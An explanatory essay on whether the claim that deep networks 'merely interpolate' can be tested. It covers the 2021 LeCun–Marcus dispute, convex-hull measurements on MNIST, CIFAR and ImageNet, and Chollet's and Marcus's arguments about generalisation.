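# Is "deep networks merely interpolate" a testable claim?

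## The slogan and the dispute of 2021–2022

"Deep networks merely interpolate" is a common criticism of deep learning, the method behind most current artificial intelligence. A deep network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers that developers tune until its outputs match a large set of examples. Critics usually mean that such a program does well on inputs resembling its examples and badly on the rest. In 2021 the phrase set off a public dispute when Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook and one of the founders of the field, answered that networks hardly ever interpolate. Much of the dispute was about what "interpolate" means, and each side used a definition the other had not accepted.

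### How developers train and test a network

A standard beginner's exercise is to build a network that reads handwritten digits. The MNIST collection supplies 60,000 training pictures, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey dots, which the computer receives as a list of 784 numbers. Each picture is labelled with the digit it shows. The network starts with arbitrary values for its adjustable numbers, called weights, so its first guesses are mostly wrong. A formula called the loss measures how far the guesses are from the labels, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions, the guesses match nearly all the labels. In the "Fundamentals of machine learning" chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet, who wrote the widely used software library Keras, describes the trained network as a very high-dimensional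 curve that training has bent smoothly and gradually to fit the data.

A network could reach a low loss on its training pictures by storing them, so a low loss there proves little. Developers hold back other pictures, the test set, and count the errors on those. They usually keep a further batch for comparing designs, because repeated tuning against the test set would leak information about it into the model. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the free online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls a model "overfitted" if it does much better on its training data than on held-out data.

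The training distribution is a statistical description of the source of the training examples. For MNIST, it includes how often each digit appears, how people slant a 7, and how thick their pen strokes are. An ordinary test set comes from the same source, so a good test score is evidence that the network can handle new items of the same kind, but not other kinds. A test item is out of distribution if that source would rarely or never produce it, such as a digit in mirror writing or a photograph of a brass house number. The boundary is fairly easy to see with digits, but large language models learn from a sizeable part of everything people have written, and nobody can list what lies outside that.

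A network passes the 784 numbers through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a given layer, often a few hundred numbers long, is the picture's embedding, the network's internal representation of it. Two 7s in different handwriting may share few dark dots and still have similar embeddings. Someone who says a new input lies "between" the training examples may be referring to the original 784 numbers or to the embeddings.

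### From a shared article to a paper

The terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation" are older than deep networks. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) go back to the work of the mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener in the 1940s. For them, extrapolation meant predicting the future of a fluctuating signal from its past, and interpolation meant estimating its value at a moment between two observations. Because time has one dimension, the two are easy to tell apart.

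Critics of neural networks adopted the terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did so in 1998, after finding that small networks of the time could learn to copy even numbers but then fail on odd ones. In a much later interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus said he had concluded that such tools were good at interpolating functions but not very good at extrapolating them.

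In January 2021, some months before the dispute, *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* reported that the test images for standard image classifiers all lie well outside the smallest convex region containing their training images. This geometric objection drew much less attention than LeCun's later version.

LeCun's version began as a reply on Twitter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had shared an introductory article by Andre Ye, *You Don’t Understand Neural Networks Until You Understand the Universal Approximation Theorem* (Analytics Vidhya, 2020). The theorem, which dates from 1989, guarantees that a network with a single hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function to a reasonable accuracy. Since the guarantee covers only a bounded range of inputs, the theorem suggests a picture of the network as a flexible curve that is reliable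 where data points hold it down. LeCun replied on 29 June 2021 that in high dimension everything is extrapolation. Ye later added a note at the top of the article telling readers who came from the argument to read it "knowing that there is disagreement about it". The posts survive mainly in a compilation by the blogger Gowri Shankar.

LeCun used "dimension" to mean the count of numbers that describe an input, which is 784 for a digit image. A modest training set can surround a new point on all sides when two numbers describe each input, but with hundreds of numbers, a new point almost always lies outside the training points in some direction unless the training set is impossibly large.

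The next day, according to Shankar's compilation, Felix Hill of the AI laboratory DeepMind called the criticism "essentially vacuous". This objection is hard to reconcile with LeCun's. If networks always extrapolate, the slogan is false and so must exclude something, whereas a vacuous claim, taken literally, excludes nothing. LeCun and Hill were defending the same technology against the same slogan, but they apparently interpreted it differently.

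Marcus replied on 4 July. His usage depends on closeness to the training examples. As he put it to Hoffmann, the systems work pretty well on anything in the training set or close to something in it, and break down if an item is far enough away. A new picture of a 7 is close in that sense, even if its 784 numbers place it outside the range of the training examples in many directions.

The paper by Balestriero, LeCun and a third colleague at Facebook followed on 18 October. They disputed two beliefs, which they called "(mis)conceptions": that the best algorithms work so well because they interpolate their training data correctly, and that interpolation happens throughout tasks and datasets. They defined interpolation geometrically and argued, from theorems and measurements on image collections, that it almost never occurs above roughly 100 dimensions. They concluded that models already in use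 must be extrapolating and, because some of these models outperform people, that extrapolation cannot be a sign that a model will perform badly.

The paper ends with a call for better definitions of "interpolation" and "extrapolation", because the ones it uses don't track how well a model generalises. Its result refutes the slogan under those definitions, but leaves open whether some other measure of distance from the training data predicts failure.

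Chollet posted a thread on interpolation the following day. In his textbook, he argues at length that networks do interpolate, but along the curved, low-dimensional surface on which he believes natural data lies, which is different from averaging pixels. In the trade press, Synced's *Yann LeCun Team Challenges Current Beliefs on Interpolation and Extrapolation* (20 October 2021) presented the paper as a challenge to conventional wisdom and repeated its definition of interpolation without mentioning that critics used another.

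Some readers noticed the mismatch at once. In a blog post of 6 November that shares the paper's title, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Ruis rebuilt the paper's first experiments in code. She began with a passage from David Hume, who suspected that people in long-running controversies "affix different ideas to the terms employed". She was friendly to the paper but concluded that it had made its own result unsurprising by defining words that the debate had left undefined.

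In January 2022 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk devoted an episode to the dispute, interviewing LeCun and then, separately, Randall Balestriero. In their summary, the hosts said that LeCun thought it "specious" to say that networks interpolate, and that the discussion had completely changed their own view of neural networks.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) published the research reply that July, in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He accepted the earlier paper's claims about high dimensions but rejected its conclusion. In the small image classifiers he studied, the numbers in an embedding vary together, so a handful of underlying coordinates can represent them all. In those coordinates, most test pictures fall among the training pictures. He sided with Marcus and Chollet. He also doubted that LeCun's criterion was the right one, since closeness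 to the training examples tracked accuracy better.

### Three senses of one word

The participants used "interpolation" in at least three ways, and it helps to give each a name.

In the **hull sense**, defined by Balestriero and colleagues, a network interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs. The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. For points on a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Ruis puts four training points at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The point (1.5, 1.5) is the average of all four and lies inside. The point (2.5, 2) lies outside, because no weighted average of 1s and 2s equals 2.5. Whether a network interpolates in this sense does not depend on what the inputs depict, or on the network itself unless one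 measures in its embedding.

In the **distribution sense**, a network interpolates when a new input lies within or close to what the training data covered. Marcus uses the word this way, and so, broadly, does Chollet. Handwritten digits show how this differs from the hull sense. The pixel-by-pixel average of a training image of a 3 and one of a 7 is always inside the hull, because the hull contains every weighted average of the training images. Yet, as Chollet points out in *Deep Learning with Python*, such a blend is usually not a valid digit, and the training distribution would hardly ever produce it. A new 7 in ordinary handwriting is the sort of input the training data covered, but it is almost certainly outside the hull when each image is treated as a list of 784 pixel values. The distribution sense is nearer to what most people mean, but it is vaguer, because "close" requires a measure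 of distance and the slogan does not include one.

In the fitting sense, a model interpolates when it reproduces its training data with zero error, as a curve might pass through every point on a graph. Large networks can typically do this, and *Dive into Deep Learning* uses the word this way. The term describes only how the model behaves on examples it has already seen, not on new ones. Chollet has his readers train a network on MNIST images with shuffled labels, which bear no relation to the pictures. The training loss still falls, but performance on held-out images never improves. The nearest-neighbour method, by contrast, stores every example and gives a new input the label of the most similar one. Its training error is always zero, yet under mild conditions its predictions approach the best possible ones as examples accumulate.

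Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, warned about the fitting sense in connection with the dispute. Balestriero and colleagues also caution in their introduction that their term is "not to be mistaken with" the "interpolation regime", the usual name for the state in which a model has zero training loss. The two are easy to confuse. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* finds that test pictures lie outside the hull and concludes that studies of "interpolation regimes" are inadequate to explain generalisation. But if those studies concern zero training error, the location of the test pictures does not contradict them. The claim that large networks can interpolate their data is a textbook fact in the fitting sense but almost always false of new inputs in the hull sense.

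### The slogan as a forecast

People use the slogan to predict where systems will fail, which is probably why they argued over a definition for a year. Chollet tells readers of Deep Learning with Python never to expect "anything more than crude interpolation between its training samples" from a deep learning model. He concludes that the best way to improve a model is to train it on more or better data, so that new cases fall near old ones. The word "merely" adds a comparison with people, who in his view handle real novelty by means other than interpolation, such as abstraction and logic.

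Only the distribution sense can support a forecast of this sort. In the hull sense, nearly every input counts as extrapolation, whether the model gets it right or wrong, so users cannot tell from the label which tasks to worry about. In the fitting sense, the word has no bearing on new tasks.

The forecast was still in use in 2026. In an episode of the same podcast released on 3 March, Jeremy Howard, who teaches the fast.ai course and contributed to the early development of large language models, said that these models cannot really extrapolate outside their training distribution. In *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a post with lightly edited excerpts, he says that several times a day in his research work, a model goes from very clever to worse than stupid, and he concludes that he has stepped outside the training data. He also discussed a C compiler that Anthropic had its model Claude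 write in the programming language Rust. Howard did not count this as going beyond the data, because the training material included existing compilers and plenty of Rust code, and he thought the model had found a point between them.

A commenter on the post asked what would still count as outside the distribution under such a generous reading. The commenter wrote that one can always say after a failure that the task must have been too far outside the distribution, "but this explains nothing unless the failures can be predicted in ...".

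## Interpolation as lying inside the convex hull of the data

The convex hull definition has a clear advantage over looser meanings of "interpolation" because we can compute whether a new input lies inside the hull before running the network on it. Predicting when a network will fail requires a criterion that can be checked in advance, so it is worth testing whether hull membership predicts failure.

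The calculation is a search for the weights in the definition. For N training inputs, x₁ to x_N, a new input x is inside the hull if some permitted weights λ₁ to λ_N (nonnegative and summing to one) give

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N.

For the square with corners at (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2), the weights 0.14, 0.06, 0.24 and 0.56 produce the point (1.3, 1.8), so it lies inside the square. Ruis searches for such weights by minimising the distance between the weighted average and a given point x, a standard type of problem called a quadratic programme. If the minimum distance is zero, within rounding error, x is inside the hull. Otherwise x is outside, and the weighted average is the point of the hull nearest to it. For (2.5, 2), which is outside the square, the nearest point is the corner (2, 2), half a unit away.

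Roozbeh Yousefzadeh uses a second check in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*. A point lies outside the hull exactly when a flat boundary separates it from every training point. In two dimensions the boundary is a straight line. For example, the vertical line at x = 2.25 separates (2.5, 2) from the square.

### Simulations and image collections

Ruis gives a reason to expect fewer new points inside the hull as dimensions increase. If new points can fall anywhere between 0 and 3 on each axis, the square covers one ninth of the sheet. Adding a third axis turns the square into a cube with eight training points at its corners, and the cube covers only 1/27 of the space. With 100 axes there would be about 10^30 corners, far more than the number of points in any training set, and their hull would still cover only about 2 × 10^−48 of the space.

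Balestriero and colleagues began with artificial data. They drew a training set and one further point from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve for each coordinate separately), then checked whether the new point fell inside the training set's convex hull. They estimated each probability from 500,000 such trials. In two dimensions, about ten training points give the new point an even chance of being inside. In seven dimensions it takes about 250, so the number nearly doubles with each added dimension. Ruis reran the simulations with some shortcuts and found the same pattern.

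Balestriero and colleagues' second simulation tested the objection that training points can easily surround new data if the data lies on a low-dimensional surface, however many numbers encode each item. Chollet believes that natural data lies on such a surface, and that the surface is mostly smooth (the manifold hypothesis). They drew their points from a single winding curve, on which one number fixes a point's position, and placed the curve in spaces of more and more dimensions. The training set needed for an even chance of surrounding a new point again grew exponentially with the number of dimensions.

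Points on a curve can be hard to enclose in a convex hull even when a single number describes each of them. On a circle, that number is the angle, but because the circle bulges outwards everywhere, a new point always lies outside the hull of the training points, however many there are. On a straight segment, two training points at the ends would enclose every other point on it.

The third simulation placed four-dimensional Gaussian data at a tilt in spaces of five, six and seven dimensions. The extra dimensions did not change the number of points needed. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) containing all the data, which they call d*. The winding curve has dimension one, but its d* equals the dimension of the space it winds through.

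They then tested MNIST digits and two collections of photographs, CIFAR, whose colour pictures are small, and ImageNet, a much larger collection in which 150,528 numbers describe each picture. They varied the number of dimensions either by keeping only a patch at the centre of each picture or by blurring and shrinking the whole picture. With both methods and in all three collections, the share of test pictures inside the hull fell exponentially as they kept more numbers, and became negligible well before they reached the full picture. The largest versions they tried had 147 numbers, which is 19% of an MNIST digit and less than 1% of an ImageNet photograph.

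The decline was steeper for some datasets than for others. To explain this, the paper counts how many independent directions of variation account for 90 to 99% of the differences between patches. ImageNet needed the fewest and MNIST the most, presumably because neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are nearly the same colour. Real patches that needed fewer directions, and so had a smaller effective d*, stayed inside the hull for longer, as the simulations would suggest.

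A defender of interpolation can answer that we should expect a network to interpolate in its own embeddings, not among raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network that had been trained on ImageNet and whose embedding has 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random and computed the share of test pictures inside the convex hull of the training pictures. They then compared the results with those from an untrained copy of the network and from a random mixture of the pixels.

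| Test pictures inside the hull, using 10 / 20 / 30 numbers | Random mixture of pixels | ResNet18 without training | ResNet18 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83% / 12% / 0% | 94% / 21% / 0% | 95% / 52% / 14% |
| CIFAR | 89% / 41% / 15% | 88% / 23% / 0% | 92% / 21% / 0% |
| ImageNet | 81% / 48% / 22% | 91% / 30% / 3% | 90% / 26% / 1% |

For ImageNet, 90% of test pictures fell inside the hull when the comparison used ten numbers, 26% with twenty, and 1% with thirty. Training did not consistently bring test pictures into the hull. On ImageNet, more of them fell inside with the network's learned representation than with a random mixture of pixels when the comparison used ten numbers, but fewer did with twenty or thirty. MNIST is a partial exception, but its figures varied widely with the choice of numbers (52% plus or minus 17, and 14% plus or minus 12).

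These percentages are upper limits on the share of pictures inside the hull for the full embedding. If a picture's embedding is a weighted average of the training pictures' embeddings, it remains the same weighted average when some of the numbers are deleted from all of them. A picture that is outside the hull with 30 numbers is therefore outside with all 512, but one that is inside with 30 may be outside with all 512. The test cannot rule out that a few well-chosen combinations of the numbers carry nearly all the information, and Bonnasse-Gahot's later reply relies on that possibility.

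Balestriero and colleagues also warn against trusting two-dimensional maps of embeddings. They took all the corners of a many-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. On the maps, many corners appear to lie among the rest. These methods are mostly designed to keep nearby points together, and they discard the information about which points lie inside the hull of the others.

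### How far outside the pictures lie

In a paper published nine months earlier, Yousefzadeh measured how far test images lie from the convex hull, as well as whether they lie inside it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so finding the nearest point in the hull means adjusting 50,000 weights, one for each image. He made this manageable by feeding in the training set piece by piece.

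All the CIFAR-10 test pictures were outside the hull, at distances between 1% and 27% of its diameter and 10% on average. The diameter is 13,621 in pixel units, so the average test picture is about 1,360 from the hull, while two training pictures are on average 4,838 apart. The test pictures are clearly outside the hull but fairly close to it compared with the spread of the data. When Yousefzadeh scrambled the pixels of every picture, the test set was still outside, but much farther away.

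The result was similar in the last layers of a trained network. In a layer that represents each picture by only 64 numbers, every CIFAR-10 test picture was still outside the convex hull of the 50,000 training pictures. This complements the ResNet18 table because this test used the whole layer rather than a random selection from it.

Yousefzadeh describes the task as moderate extrapolation. He uses "extrapolation" only for cases outside the hull but within the scope of the network's training, such as classifying a new photograph of a shoe. He does not use it for tasks outside that scope, such as a shoe classifier finding tumours in liver scans.

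He also disagrees in effect with one inference in the later paper. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that because new inputs almost never fall inside the hull, a model's behaviour there "barely impacts" how well it generalises. But the same weights determine the network's output inside and outside the hull. A classifier divides its input space into regions, one or more for each class, and the borders that training sets up between regions inside the hull continue outside it. Test pictures lie close enough to the hull's surface that where a border crosses it affects how they are classified.

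However, the data inside the hull does not determine how the borders continue outside it. Yousefzadeh separated two groups of points in a plane with a curve of degree seven, then showed that a more flexible curve could follow the same path inside the hull and a different one outside. Small neural networks behaved the same way. One with 30 neurons, barely enough to separate the groups perfectly, had borders outside the hull that varied with the training procedure. Good performance on new pictures therefore depends partly on how training happens to extend a border outside the hull. Describing the network as a curve constrained by its training points leaves this out.

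### The theorem in the 2021 paper

Balestriero and colleagues introduce their experiments with a theorem they credit to Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi (1988). In their version, N training points and one new point are drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d increases, the probability that the new point lies in the convex hull of the training points tends to one if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is smaller. For 100 dimensions, the threshold would be about 10^13 training points. Ruis quotes the same formula for Gaussian data, apparently from the paper as it stood before its revision on 29 October 2021.

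Bárány and Füredi proved a different result, about when N random points in a d-dimensional ball are in convex position, meaning that none of them lies in the convex hull of the others. For any fixed ε > 0 and large d, the points are almost certainly in convex position when N is 2^(d/2) · d^(−ε), and almost certainly not when N is 2^(d/2) · d^(3/4 + ε).

As a dataset grows, the first point to fall inside the convex hull of the others appears long before the hull is likely to contain any particular new point. Birthdays show a similar difference. It takes only 23 people for an even chance that two of them share a birthday, but about 253 for an even chance that one of them shares yours.

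The two statements conflict when, for example, N = 2^(d/2)/√d. This is above the 2021 paper's threshold, so a new point should almost certainly fall inside the convex hull of the data. But by the 1988 theorem, all the points, including the new one, are almost certainly in convex position, which means the new point is outside the hull of the others.

A short calculation gives the right order of magnitude for a single new point. Let the ball have radius 1, and let x be a point at distance |x| from its centre. A flat cut through x, at right angles to the line from the centre to x, separates off a piece of the ball called a cap, on the side away from the centre. If no training point lies in the cap, all the training points and their weighted averages lie on the near side of the cut. So x can be in the hull only if at least one training point lies in the cap.

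The cap is small. It fits inside a ball centred on x with radius √(1 − |x|²). In d dimensions, a ball of radius r has r^d times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so the cap's share of the whole is at most

(1 − |x|²)^(d/2).

In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is near its surface. For d = 100, half of all points lie more than 0.993 from the centre. At that median radius, 1 − |x|² is about 0.0138, and its 50th power is about 10^−93. With 10^13 training points, the chance that any of them lands in the cap is at most about 10^−80.

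New points nearer the centre have larger caps, but fewer than 5 in 10^10 lie within a radius of √0.65, or about 0.81. With 10^13 training points, a new point beyond that radius has at most about a 2 in 10^10 chance of falling inside the convex hull. A random new point therefore has less than one chance in a billion of falling inside at the size where, according to the 2021 paper, the probability in 100 dimensions switches from zero to one.

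The calculation also indicates where 2^(d/2) comes from. Among 2^(d/2) random points, the one nearest the centre is about 1/√2 away from it. By the formula, that point's cap has a share of roughly 2^(−d/2), so we can expect one other point there. At about this training set size, the most central point begins to fall inside the convex hull of the others, while nearly every other point still lies outside the hull of the rest.

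Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, bound the number of training points needed for an even chance that their convex hull contains a new point. Let α be the smallest share of the distribution on either side of any hyperplane through the new point. For any distribution, the number needed is between 1/(2α) and (3d + 1)/α, where d is the dimension of the data.

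For the exact centre of a symmetric distribution, the rule requires only 2d training points, or 200 in 100 dimensions. For a point at the median radius of the ball, the smallest share is that of the cap. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) gives sharper bounds for caps, which put this share at about 4 × 10^−96. The rule then requires between 10^95 and 10^98 training points.

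A formula from Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, gives a similar result. As d grows, the hull of (d/2t)^(d/2) random points fills a fraction e^(−t) of the ball. By this formula, filling half the ball at d = 100 takes about 10^93 points. The formula is exact only in the limit, which may explain why this number is a few powers of ten lower.

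The number depends heavily on the shape of the data. For Gaussian data, the results of Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues put the threshold near e^(d/2), about 5 × 10^21 points for 100 dimensions. That is far below the figure for the ball but hundreds of millions of times the figure in the 2021 paper. The number grows exponentially with d for a cube, as *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) recounts, and faster than exponentially for a ball.

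If the training points are random corners of a cube, the number needed for their convex hull to fill most of the cube grows exponentially with dimension, but slowly enough that about 250 million should suffice in 100 dimensions. Modern training sets can be larger than that. A new point from the cube's interior would then usually lie inside the hull, though a new corner would still lie outside. So "more than 100 dimensions" is a reasonable rule of thumb for the cases Balestriero and colleagues studied, but no theorem covers every kind of data.

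Correcting the theorem strengthens their conclusion for both the ball and Gaussian data, because enclosing a new point takes far more data than they stated. The correction doesn't affect their simulations, which tested single new points directly. They also cite an exact formula for a single new Gaussian point from Kabluchko and Zaporozhets (2020). Photographs do not fill a ball evenly, so the claim about real photographs depends on the measurements.

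### Hull membership and accuracy

The measurements leave little doubt that ordinary test pictures lie outside the convex hull of the training pictures when each picture is a list of pixel values. All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures are outside the hull, so knowing that a picture is outside doesn't help predict whether a network will misclassify it. A network with 90% accuracy classifies about 9,000 of them correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly.

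Hull membership can also depend on details that hardly matter to the task. In reading notes on the 2021 paper, Gui Miotto points out that an extreme value in a single pixel is enough to put an image outside the hull. Suppose the top left pixel is zero in every training digit. Every weighted average of those digits also has a zero there, so a new 7 with a faint mark in that pixel is outside the hull, even if every other pixel matches a training image. A person would read it as a 7, and a competent network almost certainly would too.

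Distance from the hull has a similar weakness when measured in pixels. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, found that the CIFAR-10 test pictures farthest from the hull were mostly white or mostly black. White and black are the extremes of the pixel scale, so a plane against a bright sky may be farther from the hull than an unfamiliar type of plane in ordinary light. In a network's last hidden layer, the farthest pictures seemed instead to be ones that resembled few training pictures.

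They also replaced each test picture with the nearest point on the hull's surface, which is a blend of training pictures, and gave the result to a trained network. The network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. If being inside the hull made an input easier to classify, accuracy should have risen.

The experiment refutes the idea that a network is reliable everywhere inside the hull. It does not show that being inside the hull causes errors, because the blends differ from the original images in quality as well as position. The blends are vague, and Yousefzadeh and Mollick say that people would find most of them hard to identify without seeing the original.

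In data with fewer dimensions, some test points lie inside the hull and others outside. Yousefzadeh and Mollick examined records that the credit-scoring company FICO had released for a competition in 2018. They set aside a fifth of the records as a test set and found that 54% of those lay outside the hull of the rest, by an average of only 1.5% of the hull's diameter. A simple model had the best accuracy in the competition on this task. Yousefzadeh and Mollick suggest that deep networks have an advantage where a task requires more extrapolation, which would be the opposite of what the critics' slogan implies. However, they compare only two datasets, and credit records differ from photographs in many other ways.

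Miotto proposes replacing the yes-or-no test with a measure of distance from the hull, which some results suggest would be more informative. Yousefzadeh and Mollick found that distance from the MNIST hull separates most MNIST test digits from CIFAR-10 photographs. In 2020, Yousefzadeh and Furong Huang reported that, after compressing each digit to 100 numbers, they could identify more than 98.5% of MNIST test digits from their distances to the hulls of the ten classes. The same year, Taylor Webb and colleagues found that networks solving puzzles about shapes of changing size and brightness tended to do worse the farther a puzzle lay from the hull of the training set. Measuring distance from the hull resembles Marcus's test of nearness to the training examples more than it resembles the definition Balestriero and colleagues used.

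Their argument from the success of existing models is also narrow, because the successes they have in mind are on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures. These successes show that many points outside the hull are easy for a network, but not that all are.

Nearly all possible inputs lie outside the hull, and very few of them resemble the training data. A new photograph of a cat lies outside it, as do mirror-written digits and liver scans. Yousefzadeh notes that a network trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently classify a handwritten digit as a cat. Under the hull definition, the network is extrapolating both when it makes that error and when it correctly classifies a new photograph of a cat.

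## Interpolation as staying within the training distribution

The critics' definition of interpolation does separate the new cat photograph from the handwritten digit, because CIFAR-10 covers cats and not digits. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A deep network is a smooth function fitted to examples.
2. Such a fit is reliable only where the examples are dense.
3. Most items in an ordinary test set fall where the examples are dense.
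4. So a network's successes are interpolation, and it should fail on inputs from elsewhere.

The conclusion needs all three premises, and each is open to objection.

### Smooth functions

Watson and Chollet (2025), in *Deep Learning with Python, Third Edition*, give the fullest version of the argument. Chollet reasons that a network must be a smooth, continuous function because gradient descent relies on tiny changes to the weights.

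But a smooth function can still be accurate far outside the region of its data. A straight line is smooth, and if the true relationship is linear, a line fitted to a few points between 0 and 10 will also be right at a million. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, distinguish local fits from global ones. In a local fit, each prediction depends mainly on the nearest training examples. In a global fit, such as a law of physics, all the examples together determine one formula that applies everywhere. The second step of the argument is true of local fits, so whether it applies to networks depends on which kind they learn.

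*Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) reports a test of this. The researchers trained networks to return whatever number they received, using numbers between −5 and 5, and then tested them on numbers between −20 and 20. They averaged the results of 100 networks for each of several activation functions (the formula that each unit in a network applies to its total input). With every non-linear function, the networks learned the task inside the training range and failed outside it. The errors were smaller for functions closer to a straight line. The second step therefore seems roughly right for ordinary networks on this task, but the size of the failure depends on the network's design as well as on the data.

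### Dense data

Chollet supports the third step with the manifold hypothesis. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, which allows about 10^1,888 different pictures, and almost none of them look like digits. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he argues that the few that do are highly structured. A slightly altered 7 is still a 7, and a series of small changes can turn any digit into any other through pictures that all look more or less like digits. He believes the same is true of faces, the shapes of trees, voices and even natural language. A network that has learned this structure, called a manifold, can interpret a new picture from its neighbours on the manifold, as long as the training examples cover it densely. Chollet adds that dense coverage matters most near the borders between classes.

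LeCun has objected that no data is dense. Whether he is right depends on the number of dimensions. If MNIST's 60,000 training pictures were spread evenly over a four-dimensional surface, there would be about 16 along each direction, and on an eight-dimensional surface about four. In the full 784 dimensions, even two along each direction would require about 10^236 pictures. LeCun's objection is decisive for raw pixels, but if the manifold hypothesis is true, the relevant number of dimensions is much smaller than 784.

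Bonnasse-Gahot estimated that number for the embeddings of small image classifiers already trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, whose last hidden layer represents each picture by 128 numbers. He trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the 128 numbers into 2, 4, 8 or 16 and rebuild the original 128 from them. He then passed the rebuilt numbers to the classifier's output layer. If the classifier was as accurate as before, the compressed numbers must have kept all the information required for classification. Eight numbers were enough, and in some cases four, with more accurate classifiers requiring fewer.

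With two, four or eight coordinates, almost all the test pictures were inside the convex hull of the training pictures. These networks therefore interpolate by LeCun's own definition, if one measures in the compressed coordinates. This is not very surprising, because in so few dimensions a few hundred random points often enclose a new one, and these training sets have 50,000 or more. The more informative result is that so few coordinates are enough.

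With 16 coordinates, only about half of the test pictures were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare those inside with those outside. He fitted a statistical model that used hull membership and distance to the nearest training picture to predict whether the classifier would label a picture correctly. Distance was the stronger predictor. Pictures closer to a training picture were more likely to get the right label, whether or not they were inside the hull. The effect of hull membership varied across networks and datasets. The effect of distance was more consistent, although it did not hold for some measures of distance in the simpler networks he trained on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly.

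These results support the third step better than the fourth. All the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so the study shows that accuracy declines with distance within the training distribution, but provides little evidence about inputs from outside it. Distance measured in a network's last hidden layer is also hard to interpret. By that stage the network has sorted the pictures into one cluster per class, so a picture far from every training picture has probably landed between clusters, which means that its classification was already uncertain. The distance may therefore reflect this uncertainty as much as the novelty of the picture.

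Two other objections concern the shape of the data. One is that natural data may come in separate pieces. For example, people either wear glasses or they don't, and the pictures halfway between a bare face and the same face with glasses show a faint pair that no camera would record. If the data does come in separate pieces, Chollet is wrong that a smooth path of realistic pictures connects any two examples. His argument can still hold, though, because its third step requires only that test items have near neighbours among the training examples, and a new face with glasses can still be close to other faces with glasses.

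The other objection is that some problems have no smooth surface to learn. Changing a single digit of a number, for example, can change whether it is prime. Chollet agrees, and counts these problems as evidence for his view. In the closing chapters of *Deep Learning with Python*, he considers sorting a list of five numbers. A network needs a massive amount of data to learn this, still makes occasional mistakes, and must be retrained from scratch for lists of ten, whereas a few lines of code can sort a list of any length. But he grants that one could, to an extent, reason by embedding discrete programs in a continuous surface, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of separate points. That concession makes the claim harder to test, because a network that learned to sort reliably might still count as interpolating.

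### Local and extreme generalisation

Chollet calls what networks do "local generalization" and contrasts it with the "extreme generalization" of people, who can handle situations unlike any they have met with little or no new data. His main example is landing a rocket on the moon. He expects a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn the right settings, while engineers can work them out from physics and succeed within a few attempts.

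Chollet drew this distinction in May 2017 in *The limitations of deep learning*, on the Keras Blog, where he wrote that a network's output quickly stops making sense if new inputs "differ even slightly" from its training data. According to the 2025 edition, however, networks can now handle inputs that deviate "a bit" from familiar ones, including variations that developers anticipated and put into the training data, such as new camera angles. Neither version specifies how large a deviation a network should be able to handle. The later one also limits the claim to models that stay fixed after training. Chollet treats systems that search or update themselves while working on a task (test-time adaptation) as a real departure from such models, and says that one of them showed signs of "genuine fluid intelligence" in 2024.

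One of his examples shows how hard it can be to say what a training set covered. He writes that a model trained on ImageNet will mistake a leopard-print sofa for a leopard because its training data did not include sofas, but the standard 1,000-category version of ImageNet has a category for studio couches. The data presumably lacked leopard-print sofas, which is a different kind of novelty and would suggest a different forecast.

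### Marcus's odd-number test

Marcus came to a similar view from psychology. In the 1990s many psychologists used small neural networks to model how people learn language, and Marcus argued that these networks could not learn general rules as people do. In his best-known test, the rule is to copy a number.

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. The network had ten input units, one for each digit, ten hidden units and ten output units. It learned the task when trained on all 1,024 numbers. When trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, it failed on odd numbers, which end in 1. Given ten 1s, for example, it returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples or the number of units and layers did not help. When Marcus informally gave people a five-digit version of the task, they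 consistently copied the final 1.

He returned to these experiments in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), adding that networks trained on some even numbers, such as 2, 4, 8 and 12, could also copy some even numbers they had not seen, such as 6 and 14. They failed on every odd number, for example copying 15 as 14.

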